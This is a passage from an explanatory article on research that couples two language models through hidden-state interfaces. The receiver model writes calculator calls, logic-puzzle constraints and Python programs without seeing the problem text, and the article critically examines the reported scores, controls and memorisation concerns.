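Without adapters, the coupled pair was hardly better than the sender alone. The size of the gap between 39.0% and 68.1% is uncertain, because the lower figure comes from one run and the five runs behind the higher one had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The adapters also add parameters, which might help wherever the adapters are placed, but a separate comparison of adapter positions makes that explanation less likely. On a combined score for arithmetic and word problems, the pair reached 46.7% with adapters at the coupling layers, 34.5% with no adapters, and 22.0% with adapters in layers 3, 5 and 7.

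Flamant and colleagues think the models need the adapters to cope with blended states. The adapters may also reshape the sender's states so that the receiver can use them more easily. The scores fit both explanations. The Python pair also used such adapters, so its results do not show what two unmodified copies of Qwen3-4B could pass to each other.

### Training the two streams

Training used pairs of texts, one for each model, aligned token by token. For the Python pair, Flamant and colleagues took about 72,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-TIR, a data set in which mathematical reasoning alternates with blocks of code and their output. They put all the reasoning in the sender's text and all the code in the receiver's, and did not filter the solutions for correctness.

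The training loss is the sum of one loss for each model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_a, \qquad \mathcal{L}_a = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the penalty for the receiver's prediction at token $t$, which grows as the receiver's probability for the correct token falls. The mask $m_t$ sets how much that token counts, and $\mathcal{L}_p$ has the same form for the sender. The masks exclude the problem, the tool instructions and the program output from the loss, since neither model is supposed to produce them. If program output counted, the interface would use capacity to predict results that the sandbox provides anyway.

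The receiver learns from examples of the programs it should write. If one of them contains the number 139 after an opening bracket, the receiver cannot predict that number from the tool instructions or the earlier code, so the penalty there stays high until the interface delivers the number. The correction passes back through the frozen layers to the gates and adapters, including any sender adapters below the point where the interface reads. Flamant and colleagues prescribed the program that should come out, but not what the signal should look like.

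During most steps the receiver has nothing to write, so its text consists mostly of wait tokens, which can dominate its loss. All tokens have equal weight by default, so in a text with 60 code tokens and 340 wait tokens, the code makes up only 15% of the total weight. The system can give wait tokens a lower weight. If each counted as 0.01 of a code token, the code would make up about 95%.

To align the two texts, Flamant and colleagues put two markers in the sender's text for each block of code and remove them before training. The block may start only after the first marker, which follows the relevant reasoning, so that the receiver does not have to write numbers the sender has not yet reached. The result must arrive before the second marker, where the sender needs it. Otherwise, the sender would learn to state results before the receiver could have provided them.

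Suppose the reasoning ends at step 120 and the sender needs the result at step 200. A block that takes 50 tokens, including its output, can start anywhere from step 120 to step 150. The researchers chose a random position in this window so that the receiver would not learn a fixed delay. A block of 100 tokens does not fit, so the procedure adds 20 spaces to the sender's text to make room. The sender learns from such examples to write spaces while it waits for a result.

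The first marker limits only where a block's first token goes. For the problem "What is 564 * 848?", the calculator call may begin once the sender has read 564, before it has read 848. By the time the receiver gets to the second number in its call, the sender has read 848.

A sender that had learned to wait sometimes wrote spaces indefinitely if the receiver never made its call. In the arithmetic experiments, Flamant and colleagues removed about one in 250 of the receiver's calls from the training texts so that the sender would also learn to continue without an answer.

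Training uses complete texts. The lower layers of both models process every position at once, the interface mixes all the states, and then the upper layers run. At each position, the receiver's input includes the correct earlier code, even if the receiver would have predicted different tokens. In actual use there is no prepared text. The receiver must determine when to start a program from the incoming signal and the tokens it has already generated, and one early mistake can affect everything it generates afterwards.

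Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, does not require aligned texts. In preliminary arithmetic experiments, Flamant and colleagues used it to improve interfaces they had already trained on aligned texts. They did not use it for the Python pair.

### Which layers to connect

Each of the two connections needs a layer to read from and a layer to write to, so there are four layers to choose. Some combinations are circular. If the receiver sends its signal first and the sender's reply enters the receiver below the layer that produced the signal, the reply would change the signal it responds to. Flamant and colleagues excluded these combinations and trained 889 of the others, all with learned translation between two copies of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B.

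On arithmetic, 95.5% of these wirings did better than the sender alone. The highest scores came from connections between roughly layer 10 and layer 20. In the best wirings, the interface read the sender at layers 10 to 15 and passed the signal into the receiver's middle layers. It then read the return signal from a later receiver layer and passed it into the sender a few layers above where it had read the sender. This order lets a signal go through several of the receiver's layers and return to the sender within one step. If the interface reads the receiver below the layer where the signal enters, the return signal can reflect only earlier tokens, and such wirings did worse.

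Wirings in which the receiver sent its signal first also did worse. Flamant and colleagues suggest this is because only the sender is given the problem, so the receiver does better when it responds to the sender's signal.

The comparison of individual layers is less exact than it may seem, because the researchers plotted each layer's best score across all the wirings that included it. That maximum depends on luck and on how many wirings included the layer. The sweep also covered harder word problems with decimal quantities, where only 22.4% of the 889 wirings beat the sender alone. The margin was statistically significant for just 52 wirings (5.8%). Almost any wiring can thus carry enough information for a one-step calculator call, but the choice of layers matters more on harder tasks.

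Middle layers also worked best in a smaller sweep of identity interfaces. With the forward connection at layer 10, the average arithmetic score was 54.9% with the return at layer 15 and 51.9% with the return at layer 20. With the forward connection at layer 6 or 8, the average fell to between 25% and 31%, below the sender's score without coupling. Twin models share a format at every depth, so mismatched formats cannot explain the drop. Flamant and colleagues think the middle layers work best because the sender has built up a representation of the context by then but has not yet narrowed its prediction to a particular next word. The adapters in the Python pair are also in the middle of the model, at layers 11, 15 and 23 of 36.

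### Sending states between different models

Separately trained models do not share a format for hidden states, even if those states have the same length. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *NinaXander* that training gives each model its own coordinate system, so one model's layers are not trained to process another's states. Changing a vector's length to fit the receiving model does not solve this because, as *XBridge* (2026) points out, the result can still lie outside the range of states that the receiver normally encounters.

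A simple way to convert states is a linear map with a constant added, $h \mapsto hP + b$. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between models of the same family. They then ran the lower layers of one model, converted the states, and let the upper layers of the other model predict the next token. They measured the average loss on web text, where lower is better:

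| Lower layers | Upper layers | Upper model on its own | Joined model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

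A loss of 2.36 is the uncertainty of a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 is that of a choice among about 27. The joined Gemma model therefore predicted considerably worse, but its uncertainty still corresponded to only a few dozen tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. A linear map evidently carries much of the information the upper layers need, at least between related models trained on the same data.

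Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, had less success with a similar map. They fitted it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and inserted the converted states while the larger model, the receiver, answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. After scaling to equal length, the converted states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own, where 1 means the same direction, but they did not help. The receiver's answers contained the correct one in 8.8% of cases without insertion, and in 0.3% when the converted states replaced its own.

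Part of the problem was that the converted vectors were too short, with a length of about 0.85 compared with about 69 for the receiver's own vectors. But correcting the length raised the score only to 0.8%. When Zhang and Xin put the receiver's own states through the same procedure, the score stayed at 8.8%, so the insertion itself did not lower it.

The result may be this bad despite a similarity of 0.97 because hidden states share a large component that does not depend on the token. If this component makes up 90% of the squared length of two vectors, their cosine similarity is 0.9 even when the rest of each vector is unrelated. Kotama and colleagues found such a component, accounting for 65% of the squared length, in the shared format that they trained for two other models. When they removed it, the correlation between the models' vectors fell from 0.965 to 0.901. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026),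 in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found similarities of almost exactly 1 between random pairs of words until he left out the first token. Zhang and Xin do not test this explanation. They conclude more generally that a good match between states is not enough for the receiver to use them.

Their test also made it hard for the channel to help, because the receiver already had the full question, which left the sender little to add, and both models were weak at the task. One version added the converted state to the receiver's own, but the addition was too small to change the receiver much, and the score of 9.3% was within the margin of error of the score with no insertion. The clear finding is therefore that replacing the receiver's state with the converted one destroyed its answers, which does not rule out a gentler or better-trained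 connection.

Cárdenas Piepereit's own results also show that a converted state can match the correct one but fail to work in the receiving model. He trained a small network to convert states between models from different companies. For three pairs of models, he compared the converted state for a question with 20 candidate states. It was closest to the correct one in 45% to 50% of cases, against 5% for guessing. He then inserted converted states into the receiving model and checked whether its output resembled the right question. This worked in 23.3% of trials from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, against none with a state from the wrong question. It never worked for either pair with Mistral-7B as the receiver. Each pair had only 30 trials, so the difference between the pairs is clearer than the exact success rate.

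Ramesh and Li report more encouraging scores for different models, in most cases without converting the states. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed its last state to Llama-3.2-3B, the receiver's score on grade-school word problems rose from 58% to 75%. But both models read the problem in these tests, and Qwen could solve only 20% of the problems itself, so it is unclear what its state contributed. Each score is also based on just 100 problems. Ramesh and Li replaced the state of only one token, which leaves the receiver's record of the problem intact, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced states along the whole prompt. Between two Llama models, a linear map raised the scores on four of seven test sets and lowered them on the other three. Only the task about Alice's location made the receiver depend on the sender for the facts, and it used two copies of the same model.

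Zhang and Xin recommend training the connection for what the receiver does with the signal, not only for similarity. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later supported this. Its converter for key-value caches was trained first on similarity and then on the receiver's answers, and receivers that never saw the question could answer it, even across a link from Mistral to Qwen. However, training for use can also improve the receiver in ways unrelated to the sender. In *LatComm* (2026), a Gemma model that received trained messages from a Qwen model averaged 59.0% over a set of tasks, compared with about 28% without training, but a trained message that was the same for every input also raised the average to 54.0%.

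The Flamant interface is trained for use from the start, since its loss depends on the tokens that both models produce. A learned $f$ can also connect hidden states of different lengths, but the main experiments all join two copies of one model. In preliminary tests with a 32-billion-parameter sender and a 0.6-billion-parameter receiver, Flamant and colleagues showed that the architecture runs with unequal models. They did not optimise these pairs, and the coupling still made them worse at word problems. They leave open whether different models can usefully share their abilities in this way.

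## Calculator calls and constraint programs written without the problem text

Flamant and colleagues made most of their measurements on two tasks simpler than Tim's cakewalk. In one, the receiver writes calls to a calculator. In the other, it rewrites the clues of a logic puzzle in a language a solver program can process. As in the Python experiment, the receiver starts with instructions for its tool and no text from the problem. The researchers revised the paper in December 2026, so some of its figures differ from those in early coverage.

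### Numbers the receiver cannot know

For a typical arithmetic problem, such as "Calculate 423 + 15,000", the receiver should write `calc(423+15000)` and the sender should then state the result. A generator draws the two numbers from 0 to 100 million and picks one of four operations at random. For each of five training runs, the researchers tested a pair of Qwen2.5-0.5B models on 10,000 newly generated problems. The pairs answered 95.7% correctly on average, compared with 37.7% for the sender alone.

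The random operands rule out memory as the source of the numbers, because a newly generated problem is very unlikely to be in any training data. The tool instructions are the same for every problem, so the numbers can only have come through the interface. Tim's puzzle, by contrast, comes from MATH, a public set of competition problems, and Qwen3-4B may have been trained on it. If so, a faint signal about a cakewalk might have been enough for the receiver to recall the 11 and the 139.

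Lucky guesses cannot explain the score either. The generator's rules favour small and round numbers and make 1,000 the most common operand, at about 6% of draws. A receiver that always wrote `calc(1000*1000)` would match roughly one problem in a thousand.

The 95.7% is the share of the sender's final answers that were correct, though, not the share of the receiver's calls. The sender can solve the easier problems by itself, and training might have made it better at the rest.

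### Removing the second model or the calculator

The interface has about 16 million trained parameters, which could help the sender even without a second model. To test this without running a receiver, Flamant and colleagues passed the sender's hidden state through one translation network and then the other, and mixed the result back into the sender. They trained this version from scratch on the same problems, and it scored 48.2%, while the matching coupled pair scored 96.5%. Both figures come from single runs under slightly different test settings from the five-run average, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The extra parameters and training on these problems explain perhaps ten points of the gain.

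Another control used the five trained pairs without the calculator at test time. The receiver could still write a call, but no result came back, and the average score fell to 29.2%. This is lower than the sender's score without any coupling, probably because the sender had learned in training to rely on a result. The effect is clearest on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, where 41% of the sender's answers never finished. Nearly all of these trailed off into long runs of spaces, which the sender writes while it waits for the calculator.

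Because those pairs were trained with a calculator they no longer had, their scores are a poor measure of what a second model can contribute alone. The researchers therefore trained five new pairs without a calculator, in which the receiver had to write both the call and its result. These pairs scored 46.2%, about the same as the interface with no second model. On this task, a second copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B seems to add nothing except access to the calculator. This makes sense because it is no better at arithmetic than the first.

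The remaining gain of nearly 50 points depends on the calculator's exact results. The calculator returns the right result only if the receiver gives it the right numbers and operation, so the receiver's calls depend on the problem, and most of them are correct. None of these controls gives the receiver a message from a different problem, but because the operands are random, it is hard to see how the calls could be right without information from the message.

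For most problems the receiver only has to copy an expression, so the scores do not show that it reasons. In an earlier version of the arithmetic test, 60.6% of the problems already contained the expression in the form the calculator needs, and the sender often writes it out again at the start of its answer.

### Calculator calls sent as text

Flamant and colleagues also trained adapters that let the same frozen model use a calculator through ordinary text. The adapters have almost exactly as many parameters as the interface. In one version, a single model reads the problem and writes the calculator call. In the other, the model that reads the problem sends the expression as text to a second copy, which makes the call.

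| System | One-step arithmetic | GSM8K | Harder rewrites of GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender alone | 37.7% | 50.0% | 13.4% |
| Coupled pair with calculator | 95.7% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| Coupled pair, calculator removed after training | 29.2% | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Coupled pair, trained without calculator | 46.2% | 35.0% | 7.1% |
| One model, calls in text | 99.98% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| Two models that exchange text | 98.43% | 46.7% | 31.1% |

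Both text systems did better than the coupled pair at arithmetic. The comparison is not completely even, because the text systems had a separate adapter for each task, while the coupled pair's single interface had to learn all three. Still, there is no sign here that hidden states are better than text for sending two numbers. The coupled pair also took 2.7 times as long per token as the sender alone in a rough timing test.

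Coupling lowered the GSM8K score from 50.0% to 36.2%. None of the 889 wirings in the layer sweep matched the sender's own score. Flamant and colleagues think the incoming signal disturbs reasoning that the model already does well, while the calculator adds little on problems with such easy numbers. Their controls fit this explanation. Pairs trained without a calculator scored 35.0%, almost the same as pairs that had one. The interface with no second model scored 40.9% in a single run, so much of the loss occurs even without a receiver. The training solutions are a less likely cause, because the text systems learned from the same collection and lost much less.

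The results in the last column of the table are the most discouraging for the hidden-state channel. The problems in that column replace GSM8K's round numbers with realistic decimal quantities, so a calculator should help a lot. It more than doubled the score of both text systems but raised the coupled pair's score by less than two points. The pair had the same calculator, so on problems with several steps it must lose most of the benefit either in writing the calls or in using the results.

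### From a clue to a line of constraint code

A calculator call contains only two numbers and an operation, but to solve a logic puzzle, the receiver has to write a series of lines of code that work together.

The test puzzles come from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 puzzles about people in a row of houses. Each person has a different name, pet, lunch and so on, and the clues allow exactly one arrangement. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes there are $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements. That is 216 for three houses and three attributes, and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six of each.

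The receiver's tool is Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Flamant and colleagues designed a small language for it called ZebraDSL. In one recorded run, a clue placed the spaghetti eater directly to the left of the person with a cat, and the receiver wrote:

`@food:spaghetti.house+1=@pet:cat.house;`

Here `@food:spaghetti` stands for whoever eats spaghetti, and `.house` is that person's house number. The line means that the spaghetti eater's house number plus one equals the cat owner's house number.

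The receiver has to declare the people with a line such as `@entities:peter,eric,annabelle;` and list the possible values of each attribute before it can write any clues. It then translates the clues into constraints and writes `?json;` after the last one. Z3 does all the deduction and returns the complete solution. The sender has to reproduce that solution in its answer, although it receives only the receiver's hidden states.

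Models that read the puzzle can also translate its clues into code. In *Logic.py* (2025), a model turns the clue that the soup lover is in the fourth house into `assert soup_lover.house_number == 4`.

Here too, the receiver can draw on the sender's own text. In the training texts, the sender restates each clue in simpler language, and the receiver's line comes just after the restatement begins. In the recorded run, however, the signal to the receiver was strongest when the sender first read each clue, and the receiver had only the first few tokens of the restatement when it began to write. At least in this run, the restatement seems to have affected the timing of the receiver's lines more than their content.

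The researchers had also changed three names in this puzzle to "Annabelle", "fondue" and "Reese's cup", none of which occurred in the training data. The receiver wrote all three correctly, so it does not just choose from a list of names it learned in training.

### Scores on ZebraLogic

A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell in the final table is correct. Two coupled copies of Qwen3-0.6B solved 64.7% of the puzzles on average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. One copy alone, with up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, solved 37.5%. That baseline does not look unfairly low, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 30.3% for the same model. It reports 63.2% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B, so with the solver and the coupling, two 0.6-billion-parameter models performed about as well as one model nearly three times the size of each.

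The interface without a second model scored only 7.5%, so the extra parameters cannot explain the gain. The score was low because the sender had no solver to help it and its training gave it no practice in working out the puzzles. In the training texts, the sender restates the clues and then gives the solution as something a solver has just supplied.

Flamant and colleagues also trained a text version, in which the sender describes the puzzle to a second copy of the model, which writes the ZebraDSL. This version had about as many trained parameters as the hidden-state interface and learned from the same puzzle generator. Its two runs scored 29.3% and 31.6% on this task, below both the hidden-state interface and one model working alone.

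The text version failed mostly at writing the constraints. Of the 2,000 attempts in its two runs, 472 ended without a table from the solver and 850 produced a wrong table. In another 157, the table was right but the sender's final answer was wrong. The second copy had learned to use the solver, since nearly every attempt on new puzzles from the training generator got a table back, but it often failed on ZebraLogic's unfamiliar puzzles.

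It is unclear why the coupled pair handled them better. The two systems ran with different software and different token limits, and there were only two text runs. Text can do much better than this. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), a 24-billion-parameter model that reads the puzzle and writes constraints for a solver reaches 97.9%. The best score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison by Flamant and colleagues therefore provides evidence about two ways of training a very small model, but little about text in general.

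The coupled pair did worse on larger puzzles. It solved 82.8% of those with fewer than a thousand possible arrangements, 70.4% of those with up to a million, 55.7% of those with up to ten billion and 36.7% of the rest. It solved 22.0% of the puzzles with six houses and six attributes. The number of arrangements should not matter much in itself, because Z3 does the searching, but larger puzzles need longer programs, and a single wrong line can spoil the solution. If each line were independently correct with probability 0.97, a ten-line program would be entirely correct 74% of the time and a thirty-line program 40% of the time.

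The accuracy of models that solve the puzzles by reasoning in text can fall far more steeply as the puzzles get larger. When Lin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, it solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but only 1.0% of those in the largest size group.

Performance also depended heavily on the training data. The coupled pair solved 93.2% of new puzzles from its own training generator, nearly 30 points more than on ZebraLogic. A pair trained with an early version of the generator solved 96.1% of that generator's puzzles but only 4.1% of ZebraLogic, in a single run. Flamant and colleagues then adapted the generator to the benchmark in two steps. They first adopted its framing, in which a puzzle begins with a row of numbered houses, and the ZebraLogic score rose to 20.5%, again in a single run. They then added eleven types of clue that make up about 35% of the benchmark but hardly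 occurred in the earlier training puzzles, which raised the score to 64.7%. Many of the added clues identify both people by an attribute, as in "the person who drinks coffee lives next to the person who owns a cat".

The sender's original weights do not depend on the training puzzles, so its hidden states probably contained the unfamiliar clues too. But the interface had not learned to deliver them in a form that the receiver could turn into constraints, so in Xu and colleagues' terms, the information was not usable by the receiver.

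### Wrong names and wrong relations

For one earlier run, which solved 75.2% of the puzzles, Flamant and colleagues sorted the 248 failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Puzzles, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| A name or value that does not match the declared ones | 65% | 161 |
| Output cut off before the last constraint | 24% | 60 |
| Valid constraints that contradict each other | 9% | 22 |
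| Other | 2% | 5 |

A receiver that confused "left of" with "right of" would still write a valid line, and the mistake would show up as a contradiction or a wrong solution, in the last two rows of the table. Even if wrong relations caused every failure in those rows, they would account for about 27 puzzles out of 1,000, compared with 161 for wrong names. Some puzzles that failed first for another reason may also contain relation errors, but the difference is large enough that the structure of a clue seems to reach the receiver more reliably than the exact names in it.

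One likely reason is that structure is easier to get right than names. The training puzzles use 30 types of clue, so the receiver only has to pick one of 30 familiar patterns, which takes about five bits. A name can be almost anything, and the receiver has to spell it exactly as it did in the declaration. The arithmetic results show that the channel can transmit exact digits, but there are only ten digits to choose from.

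The sender's hidden states probably contained the names. When Słowikowski and Majewski recovered text from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, they seldom got names wrong. The names were more likely lost in the interface or the receiver.

Some of these errors might come from the wording of the puzzles rather than from the channel. ZebraLogic often words a value differently in the clue and in the list at the top of the puzzle. In the recorded run, for example, the list has "fish" and the clue has "the person with an aquarium of fish". The receiver has to write `fish`, and a small model that reads the text could get this wrong too. Flamant and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to match everyday wording to the declared names, and suggest making the wording of the training data more uniform. Measuring how much the channel itself loses would require counting the same errors in a receiver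 that reads the clues.

### The order in which communication develops

In separate training runs on multiplication, Flamant and colleagues directly measured recall, the share of problems for which the receiver calls the calculator with the correct operands. They drew both operands evenly from 1 to 10 million, and the sender alone solved none of these problems. They tracked recall, the accuracy of the final answers, and the strength of the signal in each direction during training, both for an identity interface, which passes hidden states unconverted, and for one with learned translation.

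The gates started almost closed, so hardly any signal passed from sender to receiver at first. The signal developed within the first 4,000 training examples, and then recall rose. With the identity interface, recall rose from 63% to 97% after 64,000 examples. With learned translation, recall started at zero because the translation network had to learn the receiver's format from scratch, and it reached 85% after 32,000 examples.

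Correct answers were the last thing to emerge in training. Accuracy stayed at zero for 28,000 examples, jumped to 40–60% within the next 4,000 to 8,000, and passed 95% after 100,000 to 120,000. Both interfaces ended at 99.9%. Because the sender could not do these multiplications itself, the receiver must have written both operands correctly, up to 14 digits in total, for nearly every problem.

For a time, the identity pair wrote the correct call for more than half of the problems but answered none of them correctly, because the sender could not yet use the results in the receiver's text. Flamant and colleagues describe the jump in accuracy as a threshold effect that sets in once recall is high enough, but the return connection must have been a bottleneck too. The training method does not force this connection to develop late, because the training texts contain the correct call and result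 from the beginning, even while the receiver cannot yet write the call.

Word problems show a similar gap between writing a call and using its result. Some pairs trained only on word problems, skipping the usual first stage of pure arithmetic. Their receivers still called the calculator in 78% to 100% of cases, and 99% of the calls had valid syntax. But the senders did not use the results reliably, and these pairs scored 11.8% on the harder rewrites, compared with 21.6% when training included the arithmetic stage. Because a pair can score low even when its receiver writes usable commands, the commands need to be checked separately.

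## Python programs written without the problem text

Calculator calls and lines of ZebraDSL follow a few patterns. In Python, the receiver can write loops, define functions and import libraries, so it needs a method as well as the right numbers. Flamant and colleagues call their Python experiment a preliminary probe and report less about it than about the other two tools, but their claim that a model can write a program for a problem whose text it never received is based on this experiment.

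### The pair and its training data

This is the same pair that wrote the cakewalk program. It consists of two copies of Qwen3-4B with an identity interface and adapters at three layers in each copy. Each direction has one gate, which reduces the 2,560 numbers of a hidden state to 64 and then to a single mixing value. The two gates have about 2 × 2,560 × 64 ≈ 330,000 of the 2.3 million trained parameters, and the adapters have the rest. A gate can only strengthen or weaken the signal, so only the adapters can reshape the hidden states.

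The training texts come from NuminaMath-TIR (tool-integrated reasoning), a data set from the group Numina. For *NuminaMath TIR* (2024), Li, Beeching and colleagues selected about 70,000 problems, mainly ones with numerical answers, from a larger collection. As GPT-4 wrote the solutions, a pipeline ran its programs. The researchers discarded solutions whose final answer did not match the reference and repeated the process three times. The training portion has 72,441 examples.

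Flamant and colleagues did no filtering of their own, but their examples had already passed a check on the final answer. That check does not cover the method, so some of the programs may have flaws like the one in Tim's cakewalk program.

For a problem about a sequence, the sender might learn to write a sentence that proposes computing every term up to a certain point, while the receiver learns to write the loop that computes them. GPT-4 wrote that loop with the problem and its own rationale in its context, but the receiver has neither as text.

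### The published programs

Flamant and colleagues print four of the receiver's programs and show three runs in full. One problem appears in both groups, so the examples cover six problems:

| Problem | What the program needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tim's cakewalk | 11 steps in the circle, 139 steps taken, the idea of going round | 7 |
| Counting factors | The exponents 23 and 12, the rule for counting factors | 312 |
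| A difference | 569 and 2714, in that order | −2145 |
| Sum of three terms of a sequence | Four starting values, three positions, the rule for the next term | 898 |
| Greatest common divisor of two terms of a sequence | Starting values, the rule for the next term, the positions 1986 and 6891 | 17 |
| Product of the primes in a range, modulo 16 | The range, the operation, the number 16 | 6 |

The cakewalk result is right because 139 = 12 × 11 + 7. The program's expression `1 + 139 - 1` can be read as Tim starting on step 1 and then moving 138 more times, so the receiver seems to have had the starting step as a separate item.

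In the factor problem, the number has the form $p^{23} q^{12}$, where $p$ and $q$ are different primes. A factor can contain $p$ from 0 to 23 times and $q$ from 0 to 12 times, which gives 24 × 13 = 312 factors. The subtraction is also correct, and its minus sign confirms that the two numbers arrived in the right order.

The sum of three terms requires the most numbers. The sequence starts with

$$x_1 = 211,\quad x_2 = 375,\quad x_3 = 420,\quad x_4 = 523$$

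and continues with $x_n = x_{n-1} - x_{n-2} + x_{n-3} - x_{n-4}$. The problem asks for $x_{531} + x_{753} + x_{975}$. The seven numbers have 21 digits between them and would fit into 70 bits, and the rule takes a few more.

Random Math, a site with contest solutions, gives a shortcut. Substituting the rule into itself gives $x_n = -x_{n-5}$, so the sequence repeats every ten terms. The three terms therefore equal $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$. Since $x_5 = 523 - 420 + 375 - 211 = 267$, the sum is 211 + 420 + 267 = 898.

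The same algebra shows how little the printed answer proves. Written out in full, the sum is

$$x_1 + x_3 + (x_4 - x_3 + x_2 - x_1) = x_2 + x_4$$

The values 211 and 420 cancel, so a program with any other numbers in their place would still print 898, as would one that used the 1st, 3rd and 5th terms. The evidence that all seven numbers reached the receiver is therefore the program's text rather than its output. Flamant and colleagues found all seven in the text.

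The answer to the prime problem is a still weaker check. The remainder 6 is even, so the range must include 2, the only even prime. The product is twice an odd number, so its remainder after division by 16 can only be 2, 6, 10 or 14. A program with the wrong upper limit would have roughly one chance in four of printing the right answer. For example, the primes up to 11 give 6, and so do the primes up to 97.

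### Three complete runs

For the last three problems in the table, the published traces, which Flamant and colleagues chose from successful runs, show both models' tokens side by side and mark the signal's strength in each direction at every token.

In the run on the greatest common divisor, the signal from sender to receiver is high while the sender processes the problem, and the receiver writes only spaces. The receiver then writes a program that generates the sequence and computes the divisor of the two terms. The return signal first rises while the receiver is still writing code, and Flamant and colleagues think this keeps the sender writing spaces until the result is ready. It rises again while the sender writes its final answer, as the result passes from the receiver to the sender.

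They use the trace for the sum of three terms as an example of a message with many parts, since the receiver must get seven numbers and a rule. The prime problem has few numbers but an unusual operation, and they present it as a test of whether the channel can transmit the structure of a question. The receiver's short program for it calls `primerange`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that lists the primes between two limits, and takes the remainder of their product.

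The programs contain specific numbers, so they are better evidence of which of the problem's tokens the receiver used than a strong signal during the problem. A strong signal does not establish this, because the gate responds to the receiver's own tokens, which are only spaces at that stage. The gate could open just as wide for a problem that the receiver then failed to turn into a program.

### Scores on MATH

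The pair answered 62.5% of the problems in MATH correctly. A single unmodified Qwen3-4B, with up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, answered 81.6% correctly. However, the pair solved 127 problems that the single model got wrong.

Flamant and colleagues do not give the number of problems lost, but it follows from these figures. MATH has 5,000 test problems. (A widely used selection of 500 cannot produce a score of 62.5%, because 312 correct answers make 62.4% and 313 make 62.6%.) The pair therefore solved about 3,125 problems and the single model about 4,080. If 127 of the pair's successes were new, both systems solved the other 2,998, and the rest of the table follows:

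| | Single model right | Single model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair right | 2,998 | 127 | 3,125 |
| Pair wrong | 1,082 | 793 | 1,875 |
| Total | 4,080 | 920 | 5,000 |

The coupled system failed about 1,080 problems that the single model solved, and solved 127 that the single model failed. Choosing the correct answer whenever either system produced one would raise the score to only 84.1%, 2.5 points above the single model alone.

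Some of the 127 wins may be due to chance. A language model picks its tokens at random, so two runs of the same model solve different sets of problems. Suppose the single model has an even chance of solving each of 508 problems and always gets the same result on the other 4,492. It would fail about 254 of the 508 on a first run and solve about 127 of those on a second, giving 127 "wins" without any partner or tool. The real distribution is unknown, and the pair is weaker overall, so it may not do as well on such problems. Repeating the single-model test several times would show how many of the 127 problems the model consistently fails.

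The score also has no reported range. With 5,000 test problems, the choice of problems adds an uncertainty of only about 0.7 points, but training runs can differ by much more. On arithmetic, five runs of a smaller pair with the same type of interface had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Flamant and colleagues list 27 runs in their computing budget for the Python experiment but report one score. If they picked the best run, the typical one would have scored lower.

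The researchers attribute the pair's low score to the small training set and the lack of reinforcement learning. The small training set is a plausible cause. The logic-puzzle pairs trained on 400,000 freshly generated puzzles, and in the multiplication experiment accuracy passed 95% only after 100,000 to 120,000 examples. The Python pair had only about 72,000 examples, covering a much wider range of tasks. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning would help. In preliminary tests with the calculator, it raised the score on the harder word problems by at most 4.7 points, while the gap here is 19 points.

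The content of the training examples may matter as much as their number. The sender learned to imitate rationales that GPT-4 had written around programs, whereas the single model used its own long reasoning. The training set also consists mainly of problems with numerical answers, while MATH includes some whose answers are formulas. Either difference could lower the score even if the hidden-state channel worked perfectly.

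A text version would help separate these causes. Flamant and colleagues trained one on comparable data for the calculator and the logic puzzles. If a single Qwen3-4B trained on the same 72,000 solutions also scored in the sixties, the training data would be the likely reason for the loss. A score near 80% would suggest that the coupling was responsible.

### Could the receiver have remembered the problems?

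The problem about the sum of three terms appears as Problem 3 in Art of Problem Solving's *2001 AIME II Problems*, with the same starting values and the same three positions. The AIME is an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Its problems have been online with full solutions for many years, so Qwen3-4B's original training data may well have included this one.

If the receiver had memorised the problem, the hidden states had to carry only enough information to identify it, which is much less than the full problem. Transmitting seven numbers and a rule takes somewhat more than 70 bits. Numina reports about 860,000 problems in its main collection of contest mathematics, and picking one item from a list of that length takes at most 20 bits.

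The receiver would not need the complete cue before starting the program, because once it has written 211 and 375, it can use them to predict the next numbers. A model that had memorized the problem could continue with 420 and 523. The positions 531, 753 and 975 are also easy to guess because they are spaced 222 apart. In the problem about the greatest common divisor, 6891 is 1986 with its digits reversed.

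Memory would help the receiver less with the subtraction. The numbers 569 and 2714 have no special connection, so the receiver could recall 2714 from 569 only if it had memorized that particular calculation. The cakewalk problem is in between, because 11 and 139 have no special connection either but appear together in a published problem.

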